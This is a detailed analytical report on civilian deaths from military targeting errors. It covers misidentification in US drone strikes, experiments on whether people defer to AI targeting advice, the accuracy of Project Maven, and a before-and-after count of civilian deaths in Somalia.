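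Said called this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence to fit. He thought the intelligence itself was probably sound and that the cell had gone wrong in linking it to that house and that car. Communication was also poor, and the teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add context only through a text chat. The video showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, though Said found them by careful study. He said in Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to go over the data, while the cell had hours. According to a footnote in Marguiles's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025), he also considered the lack of high-resolution video a factor.

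In his public findings, Said attributed the strike to people's assumptions, how they carried it out and how they communicated. He gave no evidence that an algorithm picked out Ahmadi's car. The full report is secret, and the Pentagon had been developing software to analyse drone video since 2017, so outsiders cannot rule out that a program sorted some of the footage. Two analysts who reviewed the case for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, asked whether AI might have prevented the strike.

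Said interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he also found no criminal negligence. The military disciplined nobody. Common Dreams, citing documents obtained by the *New York Times*, reports that military analysts raised possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Officials nevertheless said publicly that they had no indications of harm to non-combatants, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

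### How common is misidentification?

Uruzgan and Kabul are famous partly for how bad they were, so they cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the US military for years, reported in CNA (2018) that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. His examples include soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Soldiers also misidentify their own side. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during the main fighting in Iraq in 2003.

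For the *New York Times* investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible, meaning it thought an air strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan and her colleagues visited the sites of 60 of these cases, and at 35 they found both the point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

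| Cause | Share of the 216 credible cases | Share of casualties the military acknowledged | Share of cases at visited sites | Share of casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff took civilians for fighters | 4% | Not given | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Staff did not detect civilians | About a fifth | Slightly less than a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | Over half | 10% | Not given | Not given |
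| The strike set off other explosives | Not given | Nearly a third | Not given | Half |

A strike can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The figures from the visited sites are rough. If they refer to the 35 cases, as the percentages suggest, 17% is only six strikes. The reporters could investigate only places where they could find somebody to interview, which may have skewed the sample towards deadlier strikes.

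Part of the gap between Lewis's half and the Pentagon's 4% exists because Lewis counted casualties, in a war with many American troops on the ground, while the Pentagon counted cases, in a war fought mostly from the air. Lewis thinks undercounting is another reason. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he and a colleague wrote that the military should expect to undercount misidentifications when it has so few troops on the ground. A farmer killed by mistake stays in the records as a fighter unless someone investigates on the ground. Investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

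None of the 1,311 files includes a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, though one mentions a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. The military recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, and the command that had approved a strike was often also responsible for examining it. The military's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that an honest mistake, made on the best information available, is not in itself a reason for discipline. Many of these strikes may have been lawful, but the military rarely carried out the investigations needed to determine whether a mistake was reasonable.

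The files cannot be used to calculate a human error rate either. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. The *Times* obtained fewer than half of the assessments for Iraq and Syria, and its reporters found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. Lewis recommended that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people, but nobody has a reliable figure for the other weapons.

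### How a wrong label survives review

In November 2016 a US task force heard that Islamic State was making explosives in a village north of Raqqa. According to Khan, operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They struck a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions. They cited the bags and the explosions to get approval to bomb three buildings. The military's later review found no ammonium nitrate. The "explosions" were reflections from a nearby building, one of the people running away was a child, and the compound was probably a cotton gin. The review acknowledged two civilian deaths, while online reports had said nine.

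An invented example shows how a crew can become more confident in a label without any evidence for it. The crew starts out thinking a convoy is equally likely to be hostile or civilian. It then sees the convoy do four things that civilians do as often as fighters, such as stopping at dawn or travelling close together. These actions should not change the odds. But if the crew treats each one as twice as likely to come from fighters, it will end up 94% sure that the convoy is hostile.

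Pressure of time makes people less likely to notice this. In Uruzgan, the AC-130 warned at 5:31 a.m. that it was running out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes without an order to fire. In Kabul, the staff were tracking several vehicles at once. But haste is not a sufficient explanation. The investigation credited the ground commander in Uruzgan with "tactical patience", and Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance. In January 2017 a preplanned strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul hit three homes and killed 16 civilians, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched. Extra hours help only if someone uses them to test the original idea. They can even do harm if the intelligence goes stale, as in Tabqa, in Syria, where the military struck two headquarters in 2017 on the strength of single reports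 from months before. (A later section examines whether old data caused the strike on a school in Minab.)

Drone video gives reviewers a narrow view. It does not show people indoors or under the tarpaulins that shade market stalls, and analysts sometimes relied on scans as short as 11 seconds to decide that no civilians were present. They also misread what they could see. In some files, they argued that residents would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours actually crowded together into one house. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers had sheltered every night for a month in four houses far from the fighting. The task force watching the houses mistook them for places where fighters were gathering. It bombed them in July 2016 and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers, while the military accepted that between seven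 and 24 civilians might have died.

Adding reviewers does little good if they all depend on the same pictures. During the Uruzgan operation, the commander of the screeners in Florida doubled the number of people at every position, but Geographical Imaginations notes that this did not widen the camera's view. The soldiers' judgement was even less independent, because they could not see the convoy and knew only what the pilot chose to pass on. A commander who hears the same conclusion from the crew, the screeners and a command post may think it has been confirmed three times, even though all three relied on the same video.

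Reviewers also seldom learn that they were wrong. After the Mosul strike that killed 16 people, the military looked at 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after the *Times* had pursued the case for years. One analyst told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would tell the camera operators to look elsewhere. Staff learned little even from the cases the military accepted. Only a quarter of the files contained any further review, recommendations or lessons, and the forms had no boxes for the causes of a mistake. A crew that carries out a hundred strikes without this feedback gains confidence whether or not its judgements were right.

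### Safeguards

The best evidence concerns changes that the international force in Afghanistan began in 2009. Planners considered the risks to civilians earlier, and analysts used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in a place before deciding what was suspicious. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Other things may have contributed, because the war was changing over the same period, and the Uruzgan strike happened after the changes had begun. Still, the method addresses the right weakness, which is not knowing what is normal in a place. Analysts identified the cotton gin from six months of images of the compound, much of which presumably existed before the attack.

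Having someone else review the footage can also help. In Ramadi in 2015, staff approved a strike after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Afterwards, analysts in Qatar watched the same grainy footage on a 62-inch high-definition screen and realised that the object was a child. A wider view would probably prevent some deaths of people who walk into the target area. In Mosul, operators twice called off a launch because civilians had come into the frame, but when they finally fired, the strike still killed a man with a cart. After a strike on a funeral, the military's reviewer suggested sending another aircraft to watch the surroundings. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose software that would alert staff who are fixated on the target to other people nearby. But there were never enough surveillance aircraft. Lewis also told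 Khan that the military tends to use better technology to make attacks it could not have made before, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

Another proposal is to assign a reviewer to argue against each strike. After Kabul, Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, and assigning such a reviewer would be an obvious way to do that. The Kabul case is a good reason to try it, but it cannot show how many wrong strikes the reviewer would stop. The Uruzgan case suggests that the reviewer's influence would depend heavily on whom they can talk to. The screeners there raised a doubt, but it reached the soldiers through a pilot who had already made up his mind. The reviewer would need to speak directly to the person who decides, and preferably have some evidence that the others have not already interpreted. Said meant his recommendations only for urgent defensive strikes in cities,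 so they would not have covered the planned strike on the three homes in Mosul.

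## Do people correct a machine's targeting advice or defer to it?

As far as the public record shows, no machine recommended the targets at Uruzgan or Kabul. An AI decision-support system would give the people choosing targets one more recommendation to weigh, and it would help them only if they could tell when it was wrong. In experiments, people have followed wrong or random advice from a machine between 8% and 67% of the time, depending on who they were, what they could check and how the researchers counted. None of these experiments asked serving targeting staff to decide whether a person was a civilian.

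### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a program that searches drone video for people marks nobody in a courtyard, so the analyst does not look for the family under the awning. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong directions. For instance, the program labels a pharmacy an arms store, and the analyst approves the strike although the file contains a photograph of the shop sign.

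Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output when one should have accepted it. Civilians can also die from this mistake, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that there are children in a building.

One bad outcome is not enough to show either bias. Someone who relies appropriately on a program that is right 95% of the time will still sometimes act on its mistakes. To call that reliance excessive, one has to know how accurate the program was and what else the person could have checked.

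### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The usual example of trusting a machine too much is the Patriot, the US Army's air defence system. Breaking Defense (2017) reports that two of 11 Patriot launches during the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated identification of aircraft and grew worse because the Army habitually relied on the automatic settings.

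When the Tornado was shot down, the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so they fired on apparent threats unless a person overrode them. The crew may have contributed to the mistake only by not stopping it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that the automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss by themselves. In that mode the Patriot worked much like an autonomous weapon, so the case is weak evidence about how officers treat recommendations they have time to consider.

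The F-18 case is more worrying for anyone who relies on human control, because the Army had by then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in charge. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017) describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation, where a crew does too little of the work to stay practised but still has to notice when the machine is wrong.

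The Patriot crews also had very few real targets. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If a system mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would produce 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones.

The usual example of trusting a machine too little is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The Stanley Center gives almost the opposite account, in which Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly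 because the display was so complex.

The Navy's investigation does not fully support either account. It found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while people in the control room reported it descending and transmitting a military one. Kahn and her co-authors say correctly that the data were right, but the crew seem to have misread the data rather than knowingly overruled it. The sailors were expecting an attack, much as the crew at Uruzgan expected to find insurgents.

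Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the Patriot and Aegis systems to argue that an armed service can build a bias into its training and procedures. In their account, the Army's way of running the Patriot favoured the system's judgement, and the Navy's way of running Aegis favoured the human's. An order to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, but not the airliner that an Aegis cruiser shot down.

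### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much about 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice when identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right.

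Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and the statistical model was poor at predicting who would switch. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures.

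Switching answers is only a rough sign of automation bias, because someone who corrects a mistake after good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice. The participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

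| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate of doing so when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as "algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The best comparison is between the predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. In about half of those rounds, the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake.

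The figures for algorithm aversion almost certainly don't measure it. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds between them, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so the total of 516 must be nearly all the rounds in which an AI advised a cadet. The AI would have been right in about 258 of them. To reject right advice 229 times, the cadets would have had to misidentify the aircraft at first in almost nine out of ten of those rounds, after getting 77% right during practice. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. The public's figure has the same problem.

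Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that cadets were as prone to aversion as the public. These counts support neither conclusion. A proper rate of aversion would cover only the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant was wrong at first, and the published table does not give the number of those rounds.

A similar problem makes the automation bias rates too low. Someone who started with the wrong answer and then received the same wrong answer from the AI could not switch to it, but the round still counts in the total. If practice scores are a fair guide to how often people started out right, about 11% of the cadets who had the right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one, compared with about 35% of the public. These are rough estimates. The measure also doesn't count it as automation bias when the AI confirms someone's mistake,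 which is the greatest danger for a targeting team that already suspects the wrong man.

The cadets did clearly better than the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had argued that soldiers and the public should not differ on such a task. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Within their sample, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed advice less. The researchers controlled for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

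Timing also complicates the comparison, because members of the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But having seen an AI make mistakes may affect whether people believe one, and the cadets were more likely than the public to call AI dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

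The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested and trained. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

The 8.3% should not be read as the rate at which officers would approve a wrong human target. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, which they could do by shape, but a person's shape does not show whether they are a fighter or a civilian. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, since participants never had to notice something the AI had missed. The AI was wrong half the time, and no military would knowingly field such a system. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate, presumably because people stopped checking it.

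### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a task closer to the choice between fighter and civilian. Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its own answer, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot told participants that it could be wrong, and its answers were random.

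| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 135 | 423 |
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projected one. A plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, which ordinary targeting software would more closely resemble, still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

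When the robot agreed with people's answers, those who kept them became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Participants were somewhat less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which would give civilians a little protection if it also held in real operations.

These rates are far higher than the cadets', even after the rough correction. One likely reason is that the participants had nothing to check the advice against. The symbol had gone, they were on average only about 55% confident in their memory of it, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. It is sensible then to defer to an adviser who seems competent, and participants who thought the robot more intelligent did defer more. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust because the advice was worthless,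 but the participants had no good way to find that out. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trust machines more than one another.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats. It also left out military expertise and most of the stress of combat. Still, a real reviewer may be in much the same position if software gives him a name and a score but no evidence to examine.

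### What officers say about trust

Senior officers say they are wary of such systems. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer rated nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war against a comparable enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's precision and autonomy and the number of civilian casualties, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

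Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust rose from 0.59 when precision was moderate to 0.70 when it was highest. The number of civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when casualties were highest. Officers also trusted the technology more if it was subject to international regulation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

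Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, contrary to what some scholars have claimed. The survey shows that they do not approve of AI uncritically. However, it gave them the system's precision and the number of civilians it would harm, neither of which an officer reviewing a target knows for certain. It also measured stated trust, and an officer who distrusts AI in general may still accept the thirtieth recommendation of a long shift because he sees nothing wrong with it.

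Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, were similarly sceptical. Many questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and nobody who received its advice reported following it blindly. People may be more willing to reject a machine's moral opinion than its reading of an image, a task they expect it to do well. They may also defer without noticing, so what they report is weaker evidence than how they act when the machine is wrong.

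### How accurate is the advice?

How much a reviewer should defer to the software depends on how accurate it is, and little accuracy data is public. The best-known figures are for the Maven Smart System, a US platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

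Those figures describe Maven as it was in 2024 or earlier, and later versions may do much better or have different weaknesses. They measure how well it recognises objects, which is a different task from deciding whether a person is a fighter. They also don't include the rate of false alarms. A program that finds nearly all military vehicles could also wrongly flag half the buses in a city, while one that misses four in ten could hardly ever make that mistake.

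A program's confidence rating can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental Air Force targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a confidence rating of 90%. He blamed its training data. A reviewer who saw only the confidence rating would have had good reason to approve the program's targets.

### What a reviewer can remove

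Accurate software can still pick out many civilians, as can the signatures used for drone strikes. Suppose a program screens 100,000 men, of whom 5% are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians. Its list then contains 4,500 fighters and 1,900 civilians. Civilians make up about 30% of the list, even though the program correctly classifies 98% of the civilians it screens.

A reviewer who removes half of the wrongly flagged civilians, and no fighters, leaves 950 civilians on the list, or 17%. How many he removes depends partly on how much time he has. The table below assumes that in one minute he can only reread the program's summary, in 20 minutes he can also look at recent video, and in two hours he can ask for a separate source. The removal rates are guesses, since none of these experiments measured how they change with time.

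| Time per case | Hours for the whole list | Wrongly flagged civilians removed | Civilians left | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0% | 1,900 | 30% |
| 1 minute | 107 | 10% | 1,710 | 28% |
| 20 minutes | 2,133 | 50% | 950 | 17% |
| 2 hours | 12,800 | 90% | 190 | 4% |

Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would finish the list in less than two days at one minute per case, but would need 160 days at two hours per case. If a commander wants 500 approved targets a day, the reviewers have less than ten minutes for each. (A later section examines the disputed reports of much shorter reviews in Gaza.) Militaries also adopt this software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a claim that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, far fewer people are available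 to notice a mistake.

As at Uruzgan, more time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. Suppose that 1,500 of the 1,900 civilians are on the list because their phones, like the taxi driver's, are often near fighters' phones. The other 400 are there because of clerical errors, such as a wrong number. A reviewer who has only the phone records may eventually find all 400 clerical errors, but the other 1,500 will look suspicious to him for the same reason the software listed them. Civilians will still make up 25% of the list, however long he works.

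Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a case in which review works. An opaque program, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, flags an unarmed person as a threat. The reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and stops the mistake. He doesn't need to know why the program went wrong, because he can check the video directly. The video would be less useful if the program had flagged the person as a member of an armed group, since whether someone carries a weapon doesn't settle whether they belong to one.

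The reviewer also has to overrule the software when he thinks it is wrong. Suppose he has good independent evidence and, judging alone, would recognise 80% of the wrongly flagged civilians. If he deferred to the software as often as the laboratory participants deferred to the robot, he would remove only 33% of the wrongly flagged civilians, and civilians would make up 22% of the remaining list. If he deferred about as rarely as the cadets seem to have done, he would remove 71% and leave a list that is 11% civilians. Nobody knows which rate is closer to that of a trained officer reviewing a real file.

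Better software could make reviewers less careful and still protect more civilians. Suppose a new version flags 0.2% of civilians instead of 2%. It would put 190 civilians on the list, and a reviewer who trusted it completely would remove none of them. With the old version, a reviewer who caught half the mistakes would leave 950 civilians on the list. The advantage would disappear if the military then screened five times as many people, or if the new error rate held only in test conditions.

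Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers think for themselves, for example by requiring them to deliberate for a period before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in both the aircraft and the missile experiments had already answered before they saw any advice, and many still changed their answers. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped, but it did not reliably prevent participants from deferring. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that reviewers should also see how often the software has been wrong in similar conditions. Those figures would have to come from independent tests, because the Air Force program's own confidence score would have misled reviewers.

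## Did civilian deaths rise when the United States began using AI in Somalia?

Finding out whether targeting software makes civilians safer requires counting deaths in a real campaign before and after its introduction, because laboratory error rates cannot show this. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published such a count for Somalia, where the United States reportedly introduced AI in December 2017. Alleged American strikes killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before that date and at least 79 in the two years after. Most of the rise came from an increase in the number of strikes, and that increase had begun before the software arrived.

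### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to bring AI into military intelligence. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he argued that the department had to move much faster to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. The team started with drone video, because the military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, gives the example of five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026).

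Maven's first product was computer vision software, which picks out objects in images. The Department of Defense said in 2017 that it would concentrate on 38 classes of object. A label such as "person" does not show whether someone belongs to al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that US forces were fighting in Somalia. The Maven Smart System, the platform that now recommends targets, came later. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that work on such a platform began in 2018 and that the Army started testing it for targeting in 2020. The Somalia comparison therefore mostly concerns the early object detector.

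Manson reports that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The team installed it in Somalia at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Part of this was public at the time. CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) describes Maven's deployment against Islamic State in the Middle East, and a Maven officer told a Defense Daily event in May 2018 that commands in Africa also had the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

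Accounts of how well the software worked differ widely. *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, 2017) reports that in a trial in the Middle East, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time at first and about 80% after a little over a week of updates. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from intelligence staff. But Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. These accounts may all be accurate, since the terrain differed and the software improved. Kraus's account does mean that Maven was installed but disconnected for an unknown part of the "after" period in Somalia.

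### Strikes and deaths before and after

The journalist Namir Shabibi published two versions of the analysis, *Maven's dawn* (2026) for Airwars and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) for The Intercept. The first three rows below use the figures that Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) takes from The Intercept's version, and the last two rows are calculated from those three.

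| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4-fold |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2-fold |
| Share of strikes reported to kill or injure civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4-fold |
| Approximate number of those strikes | 9 | At least 31 | At least 3.4-fold |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3-fold |

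Civilian deaths rose 3.2-fold because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths per strike rose 1.3-fold. If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. By this estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. Strikes that harmed civilians became more common, but each killed between two and three people on average in both periods.

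The rise in deaths per strike is based on small numbers. If strikes had been equally likely to harm civilians throughout, a gap as wide as the one between one in seven and one in five would still appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Small recording errors could also account for the rise in deaths per strike. The rate would be the same in both periods if local reporters had missed eight deaths in the earlier period, or if someone other than the United States had caused 19 of the later deaths.

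The answer also depends on the starting date. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars totals of at least 59 civilian deaths from 67 US actions under Presidents Bush and Obama, and at least 134 from 276 actions in Donald Trump's first term. Deaths per action therefore fell from 0.88 to 0.49, although Trump's term covers most of Maven's early years. The older campaign is also a poor baseline because it included naval bombardments and cruise missiles. The evidence for a rise in total deaths is stronger than the evidence for a rise in deaths per strike.

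### How Airwars counts the dead

Airwars compiles its records from military statements, local and international news, social media, photographs and documents obtained under freedom of information law. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, announced that an air strike near Jilib in February 2020 had killed one terrorist and no civilians. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars found a post by a Somali journalist who said the strike had killed a relative's daughter. A local radio station identified her as Nurto Kusow, aged 17, and named two of the three people wounded.

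Airwars gives a minimum and a maximum when its sources disagree, and grades each incident by the strength of the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists these totals for the whole campaign since 2007:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The US accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report harm near a likely or confirmed strike | 37 | 91–167 |
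| Weak | A single source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or somebody else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

The two periods in Shabibi's comparison contain at least 104 deaths, more than the 91 that Airwars lists as well supported for the entire campaign. Unless Airwars has since regraded its records, the comparison must include some weak or contested reports. Such reports are worth keeping, because a poor village may have only one person who can tell a journalist what happened. But the number of these reports depends partly on how much attention the war is getting, and that attention grew as the bombing increased.

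It can also be hard to tell whose aircraft was responsible. According to an article carried by Horn Diplomat, the Guardian looked into five attacks in Somalia that seemed to have killed or injured more than 50 civilians, and could say only that at least two involved US aircraft. Somalia's other foreign partners also carry out strikes.

The totals also depend on who compiles them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* counted 45 US air strikes in 2018 that killed between two and eight civilians, plus up to five deaths in other attacks. Airwars later took over and refined the Bureau's data, and its total of acknowledged US attacks since 2007 was 40% higher than the Bureau's estimate. The change could distort a before-and-after comparison if Airwars had searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones.

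Africa Command's own figures are far lower. Until early 2020 it admitted killing only two civilians in Somalia, a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018, whom it had first called terrorists. The US total has since risen to five. Researchers who examined how the command handled 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya found that it had not interviewed any civilian witnesses. A spokesman told The Intercept that the command had no access to al-Shabaab's strongholds and could assess reports by other means.

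The command has also rejected outside findings from the "before" period. Amnesty International interviewed survivors and concluded that a strike in October 2017 killed two civilians beside a road and that another in November killed three men asleep under a tree. A military official replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* that "Amnesty's conclusions are incorrect." Those five deaths would be a fifth of the earlier total of 25. Official figures can't be used to measure Maven's effect, because the five deaths they record in nearly two decades are too few to show a trend.

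### The rules changed first

In March 2017 Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. For most of Obama's presidency, US forces could target suspected members of al-Shabaab only if officials judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that under the new directive, US forces could kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role.

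Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically" and that strikes went ahead that would not have before. He also said Africa Command treated any military-aged male as a legitimate target if he was with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area it classed as supportive of the group. That practice would raise civilian deaths, and it would also hide some of them because officials would record the men as fighters.

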